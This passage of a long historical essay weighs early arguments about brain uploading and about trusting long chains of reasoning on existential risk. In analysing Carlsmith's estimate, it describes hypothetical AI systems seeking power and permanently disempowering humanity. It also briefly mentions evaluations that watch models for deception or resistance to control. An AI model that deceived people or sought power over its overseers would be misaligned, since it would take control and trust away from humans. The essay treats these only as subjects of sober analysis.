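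Emulating a brain takes less understanding than writing a program to do the same work, but more computing power. Moravec explained why in *Ripples and Puddles*. A programmer who understands what a few hundred neurons in the retina do can replace them with a short, efficient program. Someone who doesn't understand them has to model every neuron, and a more detailed model needs a faster computer. Even so, Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation researchers would need some theory of how the brain works to recognise which data matter and to test whether a model was right.

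### Moravec's robot surgeon

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones. Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, records the signals there, and writes a program that models this layer. It adjusts the program until the output matches that of the living tissue. The patient can press a button to switch between the two and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the layer, leaves the program in its place and moves down to the next. By the end the skull is empty, and the patient has never lost their train of thought.

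The story is meant to reassure people who fear that a copy would not be them. But it makes the engineering harder, because the surgeon has to measure a living, moving brain while seamlessly connecting a computer to it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone with such tools could more easily take a dead brain apart and scan the pieces. Moravec's surgeon also draws on "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", so this version still requires a theory of the brain. Moravec expected robotics to produce intelligent machines sooner. In *The Age of Robots* he called direct imitation of nervous systems very slow, partly because examining a working brain was tedious.

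In 1989 Ralph Merkle, later an ally of Drexler's, wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom consider the first careful technical study. He concluded that a complete analysis of the connections in a human brain was "only a few decades away".

### Hanson on copies, wages and population

In his *Extropy* essay, Hanson asked what would happen to the economy if uploads arrived before human-level AI. His main point was that people could copy uploads. A human worker takes decades to raise and train, while a copy of a trained upload can start work at once.

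He used the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers her a loan to buy the computer and body that a copy would need. She will probably agree if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living. In symbols, she makes another copy as long as

w > m + rK

where w is the yearly wage, m is the lowest income the copy would accept, K is the price of its hardware and r is the yearly cost of the loan as a share of that price. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes w down, and the copying stops when the two sides are equal. Suppose the hardware costs $1 million and the loan costs 10% a year. The wage then cannot fall below $100,000 plus m. Moravec had found in *After Life* that the price of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years. Twenty years at that rate would lower the floor to $100 plus m.

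Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves on such terms, but this would not protect their wages, because a few willing ones could fill the whole market. A large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. Hanson thought that the first few dozen uploads might eventually fill almost every kind of job. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers, and space would hardly limit it. He calculated that an upload with a suitably small computer could live in a body 7 millimetres tall, so billions could fit in one high-rise building.

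Selection would then act on what uploads want. Those willing to work hard for little, and to value life even when it was hard or short, would make the most copies. Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expected uploads to give up any pleasure that did not make them more productive. This is close to what Bostrom later called a whimper, but Hanson was less gloomy because he expected total wealth to rise, so that people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still grow richer. He advised governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers. He thought a ban would only delay the change and make it more sudden, because computers would be cheaper by then.

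Given its assumptions, the reasoning is fairly ordinary economics, and the prediction of falling wages is hard to avoid if copying is cheap and legal. The claim that nearly everyone could gain is weaker, because it requires people to own something besides their ability to work, or governments to pay them. Hanson admitted that political systems had often failed to reach such bargains. He also assumed that a brain would need about 10¹⁵ computer instructions a second, and the argument becomes much less urgent if the true number is far higher.

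### The Oxford roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Hanson, Merkle and Robert Freitas attended, along with specialists such as Bruce McCormick, who worked on a microscope that could slice and image a whole mouse brain. Sandberg was also a specialist, with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, as Ough mentions.

The plan followed the slicing procedure that Bostrom had described in 2005, with electron microscopes photographing a chemically preserved brain. The workshop's participants generally agreed that the images would need to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 10²¹ of these.

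The report sets out eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation. It gives no computing estimate for the two coarsest or for the finest, a full quantum simulation. For the others, it estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. The years depend on whether prices follow the trend for supercomputers or the slower one for ordinary computers.

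| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
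| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are within the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The figure for level 6 shows how the estimates work. The model divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each. Every quantity takes 1,000 operations to update, and the computer updates it 10,000 times a second:

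10¹⁶ × 10² × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought something between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Even within the consensus range, the computing power required varies by a factor of ten million, and the estimated date ranges from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slower trend, this would take a budget of about $1 billion, which moves the estimated date from 2068 to 2049. The poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general think, because the respondents had accepted an invitation to discuss how to emulate a brain.

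The choice of level also affects Hanson's economics. His figure of 10¹⁵ instructions a second roughly matches level 3, which most workshop participants thought too coarse. At level 6, each emulated worker would need ten billion times as much computing power, and cheap copying would arrive 36 to 64 years later.

Sandberg and Bostrom were candid about such uncertainties. They adopted a rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that could refute them. They also noted that the time between emulating simple animals and emulating humans depends on which capability matures last. If computing is the bottleneck, people will see emulated insects and mice long before emulated humans. If understanding of neurons comes last, powerful computers will already exist, and the step from a simple animal to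 a person could be short. Yudkowsky and colleagues made a similar argument about AI software that arrives after powerful computers.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscopes show the brain's wiring better than any other data an emulation needs. But two synapses can connect the same kinds of cell and differ in strength, and two neurons of similar shape can need different amounts of stimulation before they fire. Anyone building an emulation needs these values for every cell and has to get most of them from a dead brain.

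Preparing the tissue destroys some of the evidence. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), the biologist PZ Myers admired a detailed reconstruction of a piece of cortex but explained that the stain radically changes the tissue's chemistry. The shapes survive, but researchers have to infer the physiology and the effects of drugs.

Much of the brain's signalling also bypasses the wiring. Hormones and other chemicals spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same circuit can behave differently in a frightened animal and a sleepy one. This objection came up inside the movement too. In an October 1999 exchange that Yudkowsky quoted on the Extropians' list, Robert Bradbury could not see how replacing neurons one by one could fail unless there was something "magical" about them. Phil Osborn answered that the mind was "much more than the wiring" and depended on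 thousands of such substances. None of these substances is magical, and an emulation could in principle include them all, but that pushes the required detail towards level 6 or finer and adds more to measure.

Sandberg and Bostrom knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 other signalling chemicals, and expected scientists to find more. They thought an emulation would very likely need the undiscovered ones. In their summary of complications, they rate the resulting problems as "minor", reasoning that new chemicals would resemble known ones. Elsewhere in the report, they call modelling how such chemicals act "a sizeable challenge". The second judgement seems closer to the truth, since finding out what a chemical does throughout a brain is harder than adding it to a program.

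Learning is another problem for emulation. When an animal learns, its synapses change strength and its neurons change how readily they fire. A scan captures the results of past learning but not the rules that govern further changes. With the wrong rules, an emulation might answer questions about its childhood but never learn anything new. It would then be much less valuable in the economy Hanson describes, which relies on copies that can learn new trades.

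### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* provided a test of these worries. It has 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections. Even a cheap computer can run a few hundred model neurons, so computing power was no obstacle. If a wiring diagram were nearly enough to emulate a brain, a working digital worm should have followed soon afterwards.

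A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk recounts more than 25 years of unsuccessful attempts to emulate a worm's brain. Two groups announced ambitious plans in the late 1990s but never carried them out. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University produced a simulated worm that responded to a poke on the head and did little else. The team did not know the electrical properties of the real connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model react correctly. This falls far short of emulation, because many different sets of values might produce the same response to a poke but different behaviour in every other situation. An international project called OpenWorm began around 2011 and had made little progress towards a whole brain by 2025. David Dalrymple, who started a separate project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open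 in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons replies that the worm is harder to study than it looks. Its neurons are tiny, and its head swings too fast for a microscope to follow. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. On this view, the failures result from a shortage of data about living neurons and give little evidence about whether emulation is possible.

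This is a fair defence of the worm researchers, but it also supports the critics' main point, that structure alone doesn't reveal function. If it did, nobody would need to record the living worm. Recording is also much harder in large animals, because light microscopes can image less than a millimetre into living tissue. Anyone who wants to emulate a human brain will therefore have to work out what neurons do from how they look and what molecules they contain. Sandberg and Bostrom named this as one of their main uncertainties in 2008, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call it an unsolved challenge. Mapping has meanwhile advanced quickly, and in 2026 it covered all 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

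The worm's history does count heavily against one claim in the roadmap, that there were no apparent obstacles to "attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today", though strictly the claim is only about making the attempt.

### Large simulations and large promises

Descriptions of a simulation can easily exaggerate its likeness to a brain. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as a human brain has. The computer took about 50 days to simulate one second, and it generated the connections at random. Researchers can use such a model to test software and hardware, and may learn something about large networks, but it doesn't contain any person's memories or skills.

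The most notorious case was the Human Brain Project, for which the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain. According to *Asterisk*, many people thought this unrealistic even then, and the project missed goals that were both ambitious and vague. The failure left a stigma on brain simulation in general. The article's author is building a simulation of the worm and has a reason to contrast that modest aim with Markram's, but the complaint about vagueness is serious, because without a clear standard for success a project can count more neurons each year and get no closer to emulating anything.

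These objections make emulation look distant and expensive, but none shows that the brain lacks a level of detail at which emulation would work. Some evidence suggests that it has one. People have recovered after cold-water drowning temporarily stopped their brain activity, so their memories and personality cannot have depended on the exact electrical state of every cell. However, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances sometimes spread. An emulation need not match every such decision, though. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it behave as the original might have, given the same random noise.

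### Objections about consciousness

Many philosophers doubt that a computer model would have experiences. John Searle argued that replacing a brain piece by piece would gradually remove the patient's experiences, even if the patient's behaviour stayed the same. Others accept that the emulation would be conscious but deny that it would be the person whose brain was scanned. These objections matter to anyone who hopes to survive by uploading, and to whether mistreating an upload would be wrong. They don't affect Hanson's economics, because an unconscious copy of a lawyer would still draft contracts and compete for work.

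Roger Penrose's objection about uncomputable physics goes further, because if he is right, an emulation might not behave like a person at all. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that quantum states in the brain should break down about ten billion times faster than neurons act, and that they know of no evidence that such states affect thought.

### An existing target and a calculated one

Drexler defined the target of his exploratory engineering by calculation. Cells contain molecular machines, but nothing in nature resembles a dry factory that assembles diamond, so he and Smalley had no working example to compare with his design and settle their argument. Whole-brain emulation, by contrast, aims to copy a brain that already exists. If the model of a fly behaves differently from the fly, something in the model is wrong, and researchers can look for it. They can also start with the worm and work up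 through insects and mice to people, and failure at any stage can refute the method before anyone spends money on the next.

But copying an existing brain also leaves less freedom than designing something new. Drexler needed only one design that worked, so when critics attacked one, he could choose another. He moved from free-floating assemblers to factories without giving up his conclusion. An emulator has to reproduce whatever evolution happened to use, including parts that are hard to measure and chemicals nobody has identified yet.

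The brain's existence proves that three pounds of matter can think, but not that a scanner can recover enough from that matter after death, or that a computer can run the result at a tolerable cost. The ribosome's existence gave Drexler's argument similarly limited support. Research on the worm C. elegans is the best evidence so far on whether a scanner can recover enough, and it has counted against the optimists' view for longer than most of them expected.

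## Whether a long chain of reasoning can be trusted

Researchers could test part of the case for whole-brain emulation on a worm, but nobody could run a similar test on a superintelligence or an assembler, so people who believed in those dangers had to rely almost entirely on reasoning. The early thinkers accepted this. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that estimates of existential risk should rest on "reasons rather than untutored intuition". He was defending the strangest item on his list, the shutdown of a simulation in which humanity is living.

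### An argument that nobody had refuted

The simulation argument depends on how far simulated minds might outnumber original ones. If a future civilisation had the computers to run a thousand detailed simulations of its own history, each with as many people as the original, only one person in 1,001 would be an original. The simulated people could not tell the difference from the inside. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three statements must be true:

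- Humanity is almost certain never to reach that level of technology.
- Almost no civilisation that reaches it contains people who run many such simulations.
- Almost all minds like ours are simulated, so ours probably are too.

Bostrom keeps a danger on his list until someone refutes the argument for it. That is a sensible way to decide what to include, but a poor guide to how likely each danger is. An argument may stand only because few people have tried to refute it, and Bostrom had only recently put forward the simulation argument. Even if that argument is sound, it does not justify ranking the shutdown of our simulation third, above engineered pathogens. Whoever runs the simulation would also have to be fairly likely to shut it down, and the argument gives no way to estimate that likelihood.

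Bostrom did not accept every argument that pointed to disaster. The Doomsday argument holds that humanity will probably die out fairly soon, because otherwise we would be living surprisingly early in its history. Bostrom thought it might be sound in theory, but he argued that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for using it.

### Multiplying the steps

The simplest objection to long arguments is arithmetic. A conjunctive argument is one whose conclusion holds only if every step holds. If it has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is

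0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A reader who finds every step of a long argument convincing should sometimes still think that the argument probably fails. The probability that the whole argument holds depends heavily on both the number of steps and the reader's confidence in each.

| Confidence in each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
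| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the steps are independent, and often they are not. Ten steps might all depend on whether one theory is right. If the theory is 90% likely, and all the steps are true when it is right and false when it is wrong, the chance that all ten hold is 90%. To allow for this, a forecaster has to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

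P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Here P(B|A) means the probability of B if A is true. The formula is correct for any argument, but people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities in it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy broke one version of the argument that AI poses an existential risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

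| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
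| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

The estimate's doubling in about a year may reflect only small changes in his view of each premise. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2%. Carlsmith acknowledged this instability. Low and high values for the premises gave him answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

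The table is more useful for locating disagreements. A reader who thinks safe systems will be easier to build might put the third premise at 20%, which halves the total. The AAAI panel of 2009 reported "overall skepticism" without saying which step it rejected, so readers could not locate its disagreement in this way.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should never estimate probabilities in this way. His main example is an American election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. In a passage that HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*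 (2015) reproduces, Silver explained that he got his figure by assuming a 50% chance at each stage:

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. On Silver's assumption he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and blames three habits. Forecasters judge each late stage as it looks today, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have already gone the candidate's way. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. He guessed that the markets' 74% amounted to about 90% for collecting the delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Few forecasters would have written down numbers like these in advance,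 for fear of sounding overconfident.

Trump's victory does not by itself show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence. Silver later said that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate, as quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). A 70% chance at every stage would have given 12%. An error of 20 points per stage was enough to make the final figure about seven times too low, yet hardly anyone would notice an error of that size in a single judgement about politics.

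It is less clear that dividing the problem into stages was to blame. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, stresses that Silver had no real statistical model and had gone beyond the data, which had long pointed towards Trump. Someone who assigns 50% to everything will get a bad answer however they divide the problem.

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and tested his own estimate against it by recasting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. He also replied, fairly, that using fewer premises can hide necessary steps.

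Yudkowsky's first complaint is harder to answer. If Carlsmith's first two premises came true and nothing else changed, the other four would multiply to about 10%. But by then people would have learned a good deal about how such systems behave and how well companies control them, and would need new probabilities for the remaining premises. The late stages turned out to be easier for Trump than they had looked, but with AI the new evidence could raise or lower the estimates.

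### How a believer can misuse the reply

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics would work. Kaufman answered that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for alternative routes, but found them much less likely. Yudkowsky had also suggested that motivated sceptics list extra stages, but Kaufman said in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work. He had chosen a threshold before building his model, and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

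Several readers of Yudkowsky's post complained that he had used the word "fallacy" instead of showing which of Kaufman's numbers was too low. This is the main danger in the reply. Some outcomes do require many things to go right, and anyone who treats every long list of requirements as a fallacy can no longer be talked out of a fragile plan. An enthusiast for assemblers could use the label to dismiss the chemists' questions about tools, error rates and reaction steps, although a factory that failed at any of these would not work.

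Kaufman asked for a track record because two examples could not show whether breaking a forecast into steps usually helps or hurts. The discussion of his reply included some anecdotal support for the method. A former participant in the Good Judgement Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events, recalled that its best forecasters used it all the time. Yudkowsky has identified real errors, but a critic still has to show that a particular forecaster made one of them.

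### Several routes to one end

A disjunctive argument reaches its conclusion by any of several routes, so extra routes make it stronger. With three independent routes, each 30% likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Bostrom's case for existential risk rests on several separate dangers. An engineered pathogen could end humanity even if molecular assemblers are impossible, and nuclear war would still be a risk even if the argument about superintelligence were refuted.

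But the routes may share a condition. Take three routes to superintelligence that all need much cheaper computing, which is 50% likely, and suppose that each then has a separate 60% chance. Each route on its own still has a 30% chance. Together they give

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.47

instead of 66%. Dependence between steps usually makes a chain stronger, but dependence between routes makes a set of alternatives weaker. The early thinkers argued that AI, nanotechnology and uploading would each help to bring about the others. To that extent they could not also count the three as separate chances of the same outcome.

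A disjunctive argument is also easy to pad. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Many people would accept 10% for a vague possibility they could not rule out, just as they would accept 50% for a stage in an election. A sceptic can make a danger look small by adding stages, and a believer can make it look large by adding routes, so the reader has to ask what evidence supports each number.

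### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the doubts have concerned the premises. An expert can also make a mistake in the reasoning, and no probability inside the argument allows for that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper from Bostrom's institute, proposed a correction. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

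P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The figure in an expert's report is only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report is right. In their example, this figure is one in a billion, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the report is flawed and catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

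Their allowance for error is not extravagant. One statistical study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into three kinds:

- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.
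- *Model.* In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7.
- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The paper's main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by producing "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact. One influential safety analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that this risk was below two in a billion for each year that an American collider ran. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

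The safety arguments did contain errors. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, reports that a separate team of physicists put the risk under one set of assumptions below one in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. After a critic named Kent pointed out problems, they revised the limit to one in 50,000. Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a subtler gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Physicists had argued that collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or Moon, so collisions in a machine must be safe. But people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still found the risk to be tiny.

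### Doubting alarm as well as reassurance

The same formula applies to arguments for danger. Ord and colleagues note in passing that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. Two invented examples show the effect.

| | Reassuring argument | Alarming argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | 0.1% | 90% |
| Chance that it is sound | 90% | 30% |
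| Chance of catastrophe if it is unsound | 5% | 2% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.6% | 28% |

The reassuring argument looks strong, but the overall risk is about six times the argument's estimate. Freitas's calculation about gray goo has the same weakness because it depends heavily on one assumption about waste heat.

In the other column, a reader who thinks the alarming argument will probably fail still puts the risk at 28%. A reader who gives the argument only a 1% chance of being sound puts it at about 3%, and most of that is risk that would exist even if the argument were wrong. Refuting an argument for danger only returns people to what they should have believed without it, though critics of the early thinkers sometimes wrote as if it made the danger zero.

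Carlsmith's estimate can be read the same way, with A meaning that all six premises are true. He called his 5% a lower bound because AI systems might seize power even if some of the premises are false, but he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Someone who worries about routes to catastrophe that he left out would add more.

Ord and colleagues admit that the weak point of their method is P(X|not A), which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if that argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, the remaining 10% would still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million. A critic could object that such reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has described how it could, and that holding on to the pencil seems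 just as likely to do so.

Their most practical suggestion is to support a conclusion with several independent arguments. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that any black holes it made would not be dangerous. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and natural ones made by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Even stable, uncharged ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand.

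### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, described two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model of the question, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits how much any uncertain angle can affect the result.

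His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker can discount the space charity's estimated value by 95% for speculative figures, 75% for doubts about its competence, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of similar groups. Together, these discounts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity may still win if the estimate counted trillions of future lives. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour and give more weight to the better-supported reasons for choosing vaccines.

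Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, mainly because a single wrong number can ruin a sequence. He mentions that Hanson argued for signing up for cryonics by listing ten conditions, each 50% to 80% likely, which together give a probability between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the ten should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot a condition, the answer is worthless. The method also doesn't settle the question on its own, since Kaufman broke the chances of cryonics into steps too and decided against it.

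He also imagines a drunk person who thinks of an ingenious reason to jump from a height. Checking the reasoning again would not fix the problem, because the person would be using the same impaired mind. It is safer to follow a rule that no argument is enough to justify doing anything so strange while drunk. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of the rule is right for nearly everyone. The stranger and more consequential the action, the better the support it needs, and a larger claimed benefit does not make up for weak support.

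Yet he also believes the world needs more sequence thinking. A chain of explicit steps lets other people find mistakes in it, and it can lead to ideas that expert opinion and past experience would never suggest. He admits that he at first resisted other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks because the views seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later found that those people had done more research than he had realised. He therefore recommends following such chains when exploring a question and relying on several perspectives when making the final choice.

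Cluster thinking offers little protection against error if its perspectives all assume that the future will resemble the past, as the Trump forecast illustrates. Karnofsky treats Silver's account of his forecasting as a model because Silver worried whenever his results differed radically from his competitors'. But in 2015 several of Silver's perspectives agreed and were wrong. He compared Trump to earlier candidates who had faded, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, according to Morris (2016). He also relied on a theory that party leaders would go to great lengths to stop a nominee like Trump.

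This matters for the three technologies, because nobody has a good set of precedents for superintelligence. Carlsmith tried to combine both styles. Alongside his six premises, he recorded his sense that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, and noted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He said he had "hazily" allowed for both in his numbers. That is honest, but readers can't check how much difference these allowances made. Karnofsky's advice is also about what to do, and a cluster thinker can decline to act on an argument without deciding whether it is true.

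### Refusing arguments one cannot refute

Some people go further and refuse to be persuaded by arguments they cannot answer. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended this in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, so he knew that at least some of the arguments that convinced him were false. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed and to stop evaluating such arguments himself.

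Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, supports this. Let C be the event that an argument for a claim convinces you. Then

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(C|claim true) / P(C|claim false)

If arguments for false claims convince you as often as arguments for true ones, the fraction is 1 and your opinion should not change. If you are ten times as likely to find the argument convincing when the claim is true, a probability of 0.1% should rise to about 1%. The fraction differs between people and between subjects. A historian of the ancient Near East would be much harder to fool about Velikovsky than Alexander was, and Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects.

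Alexander counted Bostrom's simulation argument and the Doomsday argument among those that nobody he knew could coherently refute and nobody he had met fully lived by. Bostrom had in fact published objections to using the Doomsday argument, but Alexander seems right about behaviour. Thoughtful people treat the simulation argument as an interesting possibility and carry on as before. This may be inconsistent, but it protects them from acting drastically on a mistake.

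The drawback of this policy is that people who follow it will also ignore true arguments for strange conclusions. It protects whatever they already believe, and Alexander points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He is glad that some people still follow arguments wherever they lead. They are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. On this view, a society benefits from having a few people like the Extropians and many others who won't act on the Extropians' conclusions until someone has checked them.

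### Long arguments that have earned trust

Some very long chains of reasoning are reliable. A mathematical proof may have a thousand steps. If each step were 99% likely to be correct, the proof would almost certainly contain a mistake, but at 99.999% per step, the whole proof is 99% likely to be sound. Mathematicians can reach that level because each step follows fixed rules that other people, or a computer, can check. When someone applies a proof to the world, however, the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions. The theorem behind Omohundro's drives is sound, for example, but people can reasonably doubt that a given machine meets its conditions.

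Engineers earn trust differently, by measuring the strength of a material or the output of an engine before relying on it, and then testing the assembled machine. Good parts can still fail in a new setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because leftover code set off a series of failures. But its engineers learned of the mistake at once and could correct it before the next flight, as the designers of Castle Bravo could after their test. Karnofsky accepts that in some science and engineering a long chain of reasoning can be so well supported that no other perspective is needed.

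The early arguments had few steps that were deductions or that other people could check. Good's first step was close to a deduction, and Drexler's calculations used established physics, which others could check. But the argument for an intelligence explosion also depended on an analogy with evolution, and Drexler's factory would work only if reactions that nobody had tested worked too.

Drexler tried to make up for missing tests with wide safety margins. Margins help when an engineer knows which factors matter but not how large they are, but they don't help much when a factor is missing from the model, as lithium-7 was at Castle Bravo. Ord and colleagues make this point about risk in general and conclude that conservative estimates are not enough unless they also allow for errors in the theory, model and calculations.

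The early thinkers also had little independent support for their conclusions. Several of them reached similar ones, but they read the same books and often borrowed one another's premises, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Claims about brain emulation were the easiest to test, because researchers could compare a simulated worm with a real one. Evaluators could not test claims about AI in a similar way until the 2020s, when they could watch working systems for signs that they would deceive people or resist control. Those tests cover only some of the premises, and they provide little evidence about how a machine much more capable than its evaluators would behave.

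## How the early predictions turned out

A forecast about a new technology usually includes claims about whether it is possible, when it will arrive, how people will build it, and what it will do to the world. The early thinkers' forecasts are now old enough to check, and they were much more accurate on some of these questions than on others.

### Dates for superhuman machines

Earlier writers had already offered dates for superhuman AI when Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that it would arrive within the first third of this century. Three years later, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build it much sooner. Garfinkel quotes that forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of Yudkowsky's record.

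| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before 2001 | Wrong |
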